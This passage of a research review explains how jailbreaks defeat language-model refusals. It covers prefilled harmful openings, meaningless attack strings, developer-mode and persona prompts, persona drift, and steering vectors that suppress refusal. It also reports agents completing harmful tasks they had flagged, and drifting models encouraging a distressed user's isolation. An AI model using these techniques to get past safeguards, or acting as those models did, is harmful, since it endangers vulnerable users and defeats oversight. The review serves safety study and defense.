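The sum runs over all possible next words w, and D is zero if the two models agree exactly. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the only options are to refuse or comply. At the first word, the trained model refuses with probability 0.96 and the base model with probability 0.20. D is then 0.96 ln(0.96/0.20) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.80), or about 1.39. Partway through a harmful answer, the trained model might switch to refusing with probability 0.10 and the base model with probability 0.05, so D is only about 0.02.

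Qi and colleagues found this pattern in both Llama and Gemma, with much larger differences in the first few tokens than later. When they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%, without any attack string.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training methods cause this. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has few chances to penalize what would follow. They therefore trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made it more robust to several attacks, including machine-found strings, which is good evidence that the strings' effect depends on how the answer opens.

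Changing the order of training examples can reduce this weakness. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), doing so raised a measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. The measure covered the 20th to 100th tokens of an answer.

### An explanation or an exemption?

The results on openings support the second step of the reply, but they can be explained without personas. The base models also continued a refusal once it had started, which Qi and colleagues attribute to a natural pattern in language. Text usually continues the way it starts, whether it starts by refusing or by agreeing to help ("Sure").

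Marks and colleagues explain little of the first step, which is where the apparent counterexample was. Calling the effect a bug may well be correct, since the search looks for any input that produces a compliant opening, and there's no reason to expect that input to work through something as intelligible as character. But if researchers can classify any jailbreak that doesn't fit the theory as a bug, no jailbreak could count against it.

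One experiment would be to keep the string in the prompt but start the model's answer with a refusal. If the string works only by changing how the answer begins, the model should continue to refuse. If the model soon answers the harmful request anyway, the string must have some other effect too. That result alone wouldn't refute the theory, because a person can also object and then give in.

Harmless questions would be more informative. A researcher could ask the model what to do about loneliness, once with the attack string attached and once with the string's characters shuffled. If the string only triggers a bug, the advice should stay the same or become clumsy and confused. If the original string produced consistently callous advice across many topics, it would be selecting a character, and the bug explanation would be wrong, although this would not refute the wider theory.

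The string would count against the theory itself only if it produced organized behavior that no character explains, such as pursuing the same hidden aim whichever character the model is playing. Without such tests, the reply is a plausible hypothesis that mostly shields the theory from counterevidence.

### Recognizing harm and refusing are separate

An attack string could change the opening of a model's answer without changing the model's assessment of the request, but only if the network handles the two separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that it does in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token before the answer. When a model wrongly answered a harmful request, its activation at the first position resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activation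 at the second resembled those for requests the model accepts. In Llama 2, their directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues tested each direction by following a request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that the refusal direction doesn't alter the model's judgment.

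A reader commenting on an online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that replying "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The response conceded that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words associated with refusal. This weakens half of the test, because pushing the model toward such words would produce "No" whatever it had judged. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger, since "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal word.

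Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the internal signal of harmfulness. But Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuned models no longer rated harmful requests as harmful when asked. Both results could be right if the signal remains but the model is too damaged for its ratings to reflect it.

To try to separate harm recognition from refusal, Wu and colleagues disabled the components most important for refusal in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, then amplified the harm-recognition direction by up to 20 times. The answers became more toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at zero. The lack of refusals is not very surprising, because the components that produce them had already been disabled.

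Their test on intact models gave a more mixed result. They steered each model toward a harmful reading of 100 ambiguous prompts. When Qwen and Mistral adopted that reading, they refused about 93% of the time. Llama refused in fewer than 10% of such cases and usually wrote something dark with a warning attached. Recognition and refusal therefore seem to be separable in all three models, but in Qwen and Mistral recognition normally triggers refusal.

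Models can also recognize harm and act anyway without any jailbreak. *SEAM* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. Agents that could reason before acting carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks, and in 81% to 89% of those cases they had said, when asked separately, that the task should stop. So a model that recognizes harm and goes ahead anyway has not necessarily left its default character.

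### What the strings change inside a model

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) compared seven kinds of attack on five Llama and Vicuna models, all now old. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens, and the paper looked for heads that push the model toward words like "Sorry" or "Sure". It tracked one refusal head and one affirmation head in each model, scaling their scores so that the refusal head averages 1 on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head averages 1 on plain harmless ones.

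| Model | Affirmation head, plain harmful request | Affirmation head, with string | Refusal head, with string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.34 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | −0.08 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

He et al. conclude that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens affirmation. For meaningless strings, their results clearly support only the claim about affirmation. The refusal head stayed as active as before in Llama 2 7B and lost at most about a quarter of its activity in the other models, but an attack built on nested stories cut its activity to 0.10 in Llama 2 7B. In one example with a meaningless string, both "Sure" and "Sorry" were among the model's top five candidate words, and "Sure" ranked higher in the last few layers. This fits the idea that the string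 changes which opening the model chooses while much of the pressure to refuse remains.

But one head can't represent the whole mechanism. Arditi and colleagues did a preliminary study of how these strings interfere with the spread of the refusal direction across token positions. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found both suppression and persistence in the same models. They pooled several kinds of attack, including meaningless strings, and kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered it under attack. Of about 10,000 attempts, this left 378 for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B.

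Some heads in early layers responded to plain harmful requests but became mostly inactive under attack, while others in the middle layers stayed active or became more active. Intervening on eight of the early heads raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 0% to over 95%. Yin and colleagues point out that this shows one sufficient way to bypass refusal, and that real attacks may use others.

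### Does a jailbroken model still represent the request as harmful?

Yin and colleagues argue that attacks bypass the model's safety signals without erasing them. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found nearly the opposite in most of the models it tested, where successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. But the attacks that lowered it most were not the most successful, so the drop can't fully explain why jailbreaks work.

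He et al. also argue that jailbreaks make harmful requests look safe to the model. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones using the model's activations, then applied the probes to jailbreak prompts. In Llama 2 7B, the probes classified some attacks as safe at every layer, and others as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last. The early-layer results deserve less weight because the probes became reliable only from about the tenth layer. Jailbreaks written as code or stories are also unlike anything in the probes' training data, so the probes may have been responding to the format.

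Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* checked its harmfulness direction by showing that adding it causes refusal, and Yin and colleagues used the refusal direction itself, so neither method cleanly separates recognizing harm from refusing.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness signal and refusal separately and found that attacks differ in which they suppress. In Llama 3.1 8B, a role-play prompt suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal on. Rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but not refusal, and disguising it as code suppressed both. They did not test meaningless strings.

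Chua and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal returned as the model wrote its answer, strongly for the role-play and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attack. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar pattern by interrupting answers with the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The later these tokens appeared in a harmful answer, the more clearly their activations indicated harm. A model may therefore not represent a prompt as harmful but still represent its own answer as harmful, by which time its safety training has little influence on what it writes next.

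### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If attacks differ this much, they may not share a single explanation. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes to predict jailbreak success on nine kinds of attack and tested them on a tenth kind. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) instead explains each successful prompt separately. The method compares a request the model refused with a jailbreak version it answered. It breaks the activations into thousands of features that people can try to interpret, and estimates which feature at which token would most help restore the refusal. It then copies that feature's value from the refused request into the jailbreak, recalculates, and repeats.

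The experiments used prompts from a collection of 10,800 attacks made with 35 methods, and models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of about six changes restored refusal, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, and only in its later layers. The paper gives its sample size as 50 prompts in one place, but as 225 for Llama and 140 for Gemma in another.

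One example was a prompt that told Llama it was in a special developer mode, followed by a request about obtaining illegal firearms. Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened one that responds to harmless requests for code. Restoring the refusal in an earlier layer took five changes. Kumar and Ahuja could not explain the last one, which strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions.

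An explanation that is local in their sense covers one prompt, which doesn't show that the jailbreak is a local exception. Six changes may restore refusal even if the attack altered hundreds of other things, including features related to character. They also counted a refusal as restored when the first word of the answer matched the first word of the original refusal. That word can be misleading, because He and colleagues recorded answers that opened with an apology and then gave the harmful information.

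### The untested harmless questions

These studies examine what the strings do to harmful requests. None of them establishes whether the same strings also change the answers to unrelated harmless questions. In an undergraduate thesis, Xu attached a learned string to each harmful prompt but not to the harmless ones, so any difference between the two sets of answers could come from the request or from the string.

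He and colleagues found that the affirmation head is already fully active on a harmless question, which suggests that a string that mainly activates it would change little. In a proper test, the lonely person would then get the usual advice, perhaps with a more eager opening. But they tracked only two heads in each model, and a string could also affect the model's character through parts of the network that they did not examine.

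## Prompts that ask the model to play another character

A role-play jailbreak tells the model to be another character, such as a hacker or a bitter tutor, and then asks a question that this character would gladly answer. Of all prompt-based jailbreaks, this kind seems the most likely to change the model's character. It is less clear how long the change lasts, or whether the model stops being the Assistant at all. It could still be the Assistant, playing a hacker because the user asked it to.

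### How 275 roles became one axis

Lu and colleagues provide most of the evidence. They studied three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which is a frontier or reasoning model. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost. They combined every prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 answers per role. Another model classified each answer by whether the tested model played the role fully, partly while still identifying as an AI, or not at all.

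Lu and colleagues computed a vector for each role by averaging the model's middle-layer activations over the answers in which it played that role. They averaged full and partial performances separately and dropped any group with fewer than ten answers, which left 377 to 463 vectors per model. They also computed a vector for the default Assistant from the model's answers to the same questions with no role assigned.

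They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The leading direction was very similar in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants near one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters near the other. On a scale with the most extreme roles at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end. On the next nine directions, it was much nearer the middle.

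This suggested a simpler calculation, the Assistant Axis, which is the default Assistant's vector minus the average vector of all the fully played roles. As a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, suppose the Assistant is at (7, 5) and the only two roles are an angel at (8, −2) and a demon at (0, 4). The roles average (4, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Scaled to length one, the axis is v = (0.6, 0.8). The Assistant's projection on it is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.2, while the angel and the demon both project to 3.2. The axis measures how far a character is from the Assistant, but not whether the character is good.

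The 240 questions were mostly harmless, and the answers still changed with the role, so a role prompt causes a global shift as long as the model follows it. This is unsurprising because the user asked for the shift. It would be more worrying if a harmful trait appeared when nobody asked for it or persisted after the role ended.

The axis seems to come largely from pre-training. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B toward the Assistant end while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious purpose less often. This fits the idea that post-training selects from characters the model can already play.

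### Steering toward and away from the Assistant

To test whether the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models usually took on these roles while still identifying as AIs. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as AIs.

Qwen, for example, normally gave its real name and developer when told to be a debugger and asked who it was. With some steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With more steering, it called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to the god of the code. Gemma preferred nonhuman names, and Llama chose human and nonhuman characters equally often. Under strong steering, the models often wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role, so extreme steering doesn't just make a model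 better at playing its assigned role.

The test of harmful roles used 1,100 pairs from an existing set of persona-based jailbreaks, covering 44 categories of harm. Each pair had a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) and a question for the character. Given both, the models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the question alone.

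This gap probably overstates how much safety training the roles overcame, because some of the questions are harmful only in context. One is a request for good ways to reduce overhead costs. A model playing a business owner known for tax evasion may respond with advice on shell companies, but without the role it is an ordinary business question. In such cases, the role changes what the user is asking for as well as who is answering. Part of the low rate without roles is therefore due to harmless questions rather than refusals.

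Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model answered the question harmlessly. For example, Llama playing an eco-extremist suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against businesses before steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators afterward.

The steered models' redirections suggest that much of the harmful content came from the role, and that weakening the role removed it. If steering had only restored refusal, the models should have refused more. But some of the safer answers look more like confusion than good character. Before steering, Qwen played a human trafficker and explained how to choose victims. After steering, it gave generic recruitment advice that still mentioned identifying people "who may be vulnerable", which it probably wouldn't have included if it had understood the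 request.

### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every answer, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model moves too far from the Assistant. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ.

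Suppose τ is 8.2, the projection of the Assistant in the earlier example. An activation at (9, 7) projects to 11, so capping doesn't change it. The demon at (0, 4) projects to 3.2, which is 5 below τ, so capping adds 5 × v = (3, 4) and moves it to (3, 8), whose projection is 8.2. The same addition moves the angel from (8, −2) to (11, 2), which also projects to 8.2. Both now match the Assistant along the axis, but the difference between them is unchanged.

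Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their earlier role and trait experiments, which was close to the Assistant's average. Capping one layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of each network. They report no capping results for Gemma.

Harmful answers to the role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues chose these settings by comparing many options on the same kinds of test, so the reduction could be somewhat smaller on new jailbreaks.

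### What the remaining harmful answers imply

If a model gave harmful answers to 80 of 100 role-play jailbreaks, a 60% reduction would leave 32, still far more than the models gave without a role. The experiment can't show that 60% of the jailbreak depends on character and the other 40% is a local failure of refusal.

One reason is that capping restores only one aspect of the Assistant. In the example, the capped demon is at (3, 8), still as far from the angel as before and not at the Assistant's position of (7, 5). A character could remain harmful after capping because it differs from the Assistant in ways the axis doesn't measure. Separating angels from demons would require a direction for a specific trait, such as malice or willingness to comply. Lu and colleagues also point out that the Assistant may not correspond to a single straight direction.

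Some of the remaining answers may be local failures. Chua and colleagues found that a role-play prompt suppressed refusal in Llama 3.1 8B without suppressing the model's harmfulness signal. If refusal stays suppressed after capping, the model could answer a harmful question while otherwise resembling the Assistant. The threshold also matters, because Lu and colleagues chose it to balance safety against ability rather than to remove every trace of the role.

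The 60% figure also reflects more than character. The Assistant differs from ghosts and bards in tone and caution as well as identity, and the axis may include part of the mechanism for refusing. A useful test would be to cap the refusal direction in the same way. If that stopped the same jailbreaks, the effect of capping the Assistant Axis would be much weaker evidence that the model's character had changed.

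### Carry-over to the next request

Lu and colleagues also tested whether playing a role affects how a model answers a later harmful request. In the first turn, they gave the model one of the 275 roles and one of ten unrelated questions. In the second, they asked a harmful question, such as one about running a ransomware attack. They tried 440 harmful questions after each of the 2,750 openings, for a total of 1.21 million combinations.

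The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model answered the second question harmfully, and it very rarely did so when the first answer was near that end. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so the position of the first answer accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm between openings.

Much of the rest depended on which character the model played. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant in the real experiment too, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the Assistant makes harmful traits possible without making them inevitable. A model playing an angel would answer harmless questions differently from the Assistant, but that doesn't make it a danger to the person asking.

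As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, though, the attack was still in the conversation when the model read the second question. The model may still have been following the role prompt, so the result doesn't show that the role left a lasting state.

### How long a role lasts

Other results suggest that a model's position on the axis changes quickly. Lu and colleagues represented the meaning of each of 15,000 user messages from simulated conversations as a list of numbers, then used these to predict the next answer's position. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, depending on the model, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer.

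The two figures are compatible. Suppose a message always brings the model to position 5. If the model was at 8, it moves by −3, and if it was at 2, it moves by +3. The message predicts the position perfectly, but predicting the movement also requires knowing where the model started.

Lu and colleagues infer that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. The evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it, because messages in the same conversation tend to be alike. If a user's tenth message is about grief, the previous nine probably are too, so some of the tenth message's predictive power may belong to them. Putting the same message at the end of different conversations would separate its effect from that of the earlier messages.

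In one case study, a model moved away from the Assistant persona and then back. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its projection fell, and it answered a series of unethical requests. Questions about the character's background lowered the projection further, while practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, raised it. After enough practical questions, the projection returned to the Assistant's normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request, about a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs.

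Qwen recovered even though the role prompt was still in the conversation, which counts against Nardo's conjecture that a switch to a bad character is permanent. But the recovery was limited, since Qwen still answered the passport question half the time even though its projection looked normal. The passport request also differed from the earlier ones, and Qwen might have refused it more often even at the start. Making the passport request both before and after the practical questions would show how much the return to the Assistant contributed to the refusals.

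### Drift without an attack

A model can also move away from the Assistant when nobody asks it to. Lu and colleagues gave three target models no role and had other models, playing users, talk with them about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject. The target models generally stayed near the Assistant in coding and writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. All three moved away when discussing emotional problems and the nature of AI, whichever model played the user.

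Some of these conversations resemble the loneliness question in the four tests of spread. In one, a simulated user confided in Qwen about a traumatic experience and became more and more withdrawn. Qwen promised to be there forever and did not encourage contact with other people. In another, Llama first described itself as a source of assistance but ended by endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In a third, the user's family was worried about them, and Qwen told the user that they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

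A missing refusal can't explain these answers. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with capping, the models gave more measured replies and suggested contact with other people. These conversations are better evidence of a harmful change in character than the role-play jailbreaks, because the user never asked for the harmful character. But they are individual examples chosen to show what can go wrong, so they don't establish how often it does. The answers also resemble those of an overly agreeable Assistant.

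Research on the features inside models suggests how such drift might happen. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) identified a state it calls Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model speaks as a character instead of describing one. One feature linked to this state was active in 4.3% of Gemma 3 4B's ordinary answers, compared with 23% when users expressed stress and 16.2% when they expressed anger. Some of the answers to these users included stage directions, although nobody had asked the model to perform.

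Danilov and colleagues then ran ten-turn conversations starting from 12 emotional and 12 neutral prompts. With the emotional prompts, Gemma's feature rose at once and averaged 72% of its usual level in role-play. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B started at zero and reached the role-play level by the fourth turn. Both features stayed close to zero in the neutral conversations. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama kept refusing on safety grounds. A model can therefore become immersed in a character and still refuse, which suggests that immersion and refusal are at least partly separate.

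*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, tested a short reminder that the model is an AI assistant, along with an example of the required output format. This improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four kinds of formatting task, but a similar insertion that didn't mention identity worked just as well. An intervention that mentions the persona may therefore work for reasons unrelated to the persona.

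### An actor or a different character?

When a model answers as an insider trader, the Assistant may be playing a part, or the model may have stopped being the Assistant. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which is about whether language models have anything like pleasant or unpleasant feelings, describes situational role-play as the Assistant temporarily taking on a part. It distinguishes this from the persona selection view, in which the Assistant is a character that the model plays. On that view, an Assistant pretending to be a trader would be a character playing another character. If the persona had really changed, the model would be playing only the trader.

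Asking a model whether it is role-playing gives some evidence that it is acting. Without steering, Lu and colleagues' Llama often gave itself a human name when assigned a harmless role, but when told to be an economist and asked whether it was role-playing, it answered yes. After steering away from the Assistant, it no longer acknowledged the role-play and described itself as an economist attuned to the rhythms of the market. The unsteered model could apparently still distinguish itself from the role, but an answer about role-playing may itself be part of the performance.

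Danilov and colleagues looked for traces of the Assistant in Gemma's features when it answered as itself, when it played one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and when it wrote a story. Features for the Assistant's typical behavior, such as offering help, were active on average in 82% of ordinary answers and 57% of role-play answers, and were almost entirely absent in story characters. The results for Llama were similar. When the researchers suppressed the features for immersion, Gemma tended to sound like an assistant trying to portray a character rather than like the character.

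So a played role seems to keep part of the Assistant, while a character in a story does not. Danilov and colleagues leave open whether the role is an altered Assistant or a separate speaker built partly from the same components. Their four roles were also harmless. A con artist might lose more of the Assistant's habits than a janitor who offers help, because the janitor's role doesn't conflict with those habits.

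### What the character believes and chooses

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that plays a character comes to believe what the character believed. They had models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. To measure belief, they trained a probe on true and false statements, then applied it to statements that are now known to be false but that the character would have accepted, such as that light waves travel through an invisible ether.

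When prompted to play a character, the model answered every question about its identity, such as where it was born, as that character. The probe rated the character's false beliefs somewhat more plausible than other falsehoods on the same topics, but still much closer to those falsehoods than to true statements. Models fine-tuned on answers in character behaved similarly. When challenged, they defended the character's false beliefs only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. They often gave up the claim but kept speaking as the character.

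More intensive training had a larger effect. It combined answers written to fit a description of the character with the model's own reflections in that character's voice. After this training, Llama defended the false beliefs 62% of the time, and its internal signal of truth also began to shift. Two models can therefore sound equally like Darwin but differ in how committed they are to his beliefs. The short prompts used in role-play jailbreaks are much more like the methods that produced little commitment.

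*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found much larger internal changes but interpreted them similarly. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the model's signal for what is factual flipped back and forth depending on which side it was playing. The paper attributes this to role-playing rather than to a deeper change in what the model knows, and the quick reversal supports that reading. But if acting can either move the signal or leave it unchanged, the signal alone can't show whether the model is acting.

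Checking what a model believes is also an incomplete test for harmful roles. A con artist and an honest person can agree on every fact, including that fraud hurts its victims, and still choose to act differently.

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the characters in 40 stories, starting partway through each one. At 3,846 decisions, they compared the model's choice in character with its choice in the same situation without the character's personality, relationships and goals. In about three-quarters of decisions, the choice the model made without those details was already one the character might have made. The assigned persona changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one in five decisions.

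When the model and the character differed, the model was usually more cautious. Only seven of 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, and many stories stopped in a standoff. The model's own temperament seems to persist whichever character it plays. But in five of the six models, when the persona called for force, threats, theft or deception, the character went through with it about 80% of the time. These acts harm nobody in a story, so the result doesn't show that the same models would give a user working instructions for fraud.

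### Telling the two apart

A better test would put the loneliness question to a model playing a harmful role, such as the insider trader. An Assistant playing the trader might keep the trader's voice but give kind advice, or drop the role if the user seemed at risk. A model that had fully become a callous trader would have no reason to do either. The role prompt should describe the trader as willing to break financial rules without mentioning kindness, so that any cruelty comes from the model's idea of such a person rather than from an instruction.

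Asking again with the role prompt deleted would also help, because an actor should stop once nothing in the conversation calls for a performance.

Lu and colleagues already generated data for part of this test. In the first turns of their carry-over experiment, 275 characters answered questions unrelated to the harmful requests that followed. The researchers measured how far those answers were from the Assistant. Grading the same answers for cruelty or dangerous advice would show which roles also changed how the model treats someone who asks for nothing harmful.

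## Measuring and steering character inside the model

A persona vector is a direction for a single character trait, such as callousness or sycophancy, so it might distinguish an angel from a demon, which the Assistant Axis can't do. If a jailbreak makes a model callous, the model's activations should move along the callous direction even when it answers a harmless question. Researchers can also steer along a persona vector to test whether a change of character is enough to stop a model from refusing.

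### Building a persona vector

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Persona Vectors*. They built vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, according to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026). Steering with these vectors could induce or suppress misconduct.

The method starts with a description of the trait. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used it to build a tool for people who design chatbots. For empathy, they had a language model write five pairs of opposed system prompts. One prompt in a pair asked for compassion, and the other asked for detachment and told the model to treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. The language model also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost their job.

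Karny and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B every question under every prompt, producing 400 answers. Another model scored each answer for empathy from 0 to 100. The researchers kept answers to the compassionate prompts that scored above 50 and those to the detached prompts that scored below 50. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, and then over the answers in each group. As with the refusal direction, the persona vector is the difference between the two averages.

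As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher wants a direction for callousness. Two callous answers have activations (7, 1) and (5, 3), and two kind ones have (1, 6) and (3, 4). A fifth answer came from a callous prompt but turned out kind, so the researcher drops it. The callous average is (6, 2) and the kind average is (2, 5). Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, −3), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, −0.6).

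The researcher has two new system prompts, whose last tokens have activations (5, 1) and (2, 4). Their projections are 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 and 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8. The first prompt should therefore produce the more callous chatbot, a prediction the researcher can make before the model generates any text.

The procedure takes so little human work that researchers can repeat it for many traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53, and Lu and colleagues started from 240. But the vector depends heavily on the opposed prompts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, one of the prompts for evil describes a man who finds deep satisfaction in other people's pain. A vector built from such an extreme character could fail to detect an adviser who is merely careless with a lonely person.

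### Predicting a trait before the answer

To test their vectors, Karny and colleagues had a language model write system prompts to elicit each trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They projected the activation at each prompt's last token onto the trait's vector and computed R², the share of the variation in projections that the levels account for. R² was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, humor and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination.

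These results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Karny and colleagues compared the projection with the prompt's instructions, not with the model's response. They also chose the layer with the highest average R² on these same prompts, so the figures could be lower on new ones.

A projection with a high R² can also miss small differences. Suppose the projection is 0 for levels 1 and 2, 0.5 for level 3, and 1 for levels 4 and 5. Its R² is 0.90, as high as the best result in the study, yet it can't distinguish the two lowest levels or the two highest. A projection like this would detect a prompt that demands cruelty but could easily miss a jailbreak that makes the model slightly less kind, which is the case where a warning would be most useful.

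Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts produced larger projections than longer ones with the same meaning. Anyone comparing a long jailbreak with a short ordinary request would have to account for this effect of length.

### Steering toward compliance

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, used a persona vector to test whether character controls refusal. They first built vectors for four pairs of opposite traits, such as hostile and patient, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with the antisocial vectors made answers more hostile, while the prosocial ones made answers more attentive to feelings. The two vectors in each pair had roughly mirror-image effects even though Zhong and Li built them separately, which suggests the vectors captured something real about behavior.

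They then built a "compliant" vector and added it at layer 20 (of 32 in Llama and 28 in Qwen) while the models answered 313 harmful requests. In some runs they also added the refusal direction at an earlier or later layer, and in others they removed the compliant direction again. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

| Condition | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4 | 69.0 |
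| Compliant vector added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Same, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Same, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Same, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
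| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

Steering reduced Llama's refusals from 97% to 2%, but automatic judges flagged only 42% of the steered answers as harmful. The other 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, and Zhong and Li describe such answers as typically incoherent or off-topic. However, about a quarter of Qwen's answers fell into this category even without steering, so it probably also includes safe answers that lack the usual refusal phrases.

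Zhong and Li conclude that the steered model still computes a refusal but does not express it. They build on earlier work that divides refusal into three stages: detecting harm, forming a signal along the refusal direction, and turning that signal into words in later layers. If compliant steering only prevented the signal from forming, adding the signal at layer 14 should have restored refusal. It didn't, but adding it at layer 22, after the steering, restored refusal partly in Llama and fully in Qwen. They infer that the persona blocks an existing signal between these two layers.

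### Results that follow from the design

Part of this conclusion follows from the experiment's design. Steering at layer 20 can't affect the first 19 layers while the model reads the request, so any refusal signal those layers compute must survive. Every layer processes a jailbreak prompt, however, so the prompt could prevent the signal from forming. An experiment that steers only from layer 20 can't show whether this happens.

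The most impressive figure in the table, Llama's recovery to 96.8%, is also due in large part to the experiment's design. Zhong and Li added the compliant vector at layer 20 and removed the compliant direction immediately afterward at the same layer. In the invented example from before, the compliant direction is (0.8, −0.6) and the original activation is (2, 4). Steering adds 5 times the direction and gives (6, 1). Removing the direction then gives (2.64, 3.52), the same result as removing it from the original activation. Because the removal erases the steering, a return to normal refusal is unsurprising. Removal at layer 18 had to fail because the steering was added two layers later.

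The layer 22 results are more informative. The compliant vector had passed through two more layers by that point, but removing its direction still restored most of Llama's refusals and all of Qwen's. Removing it at layer 24 worked much less well, presumably because the layers in between had already acted on the vector. This supports the claim that something in these layers responds to the compliant direction and affects refusal.

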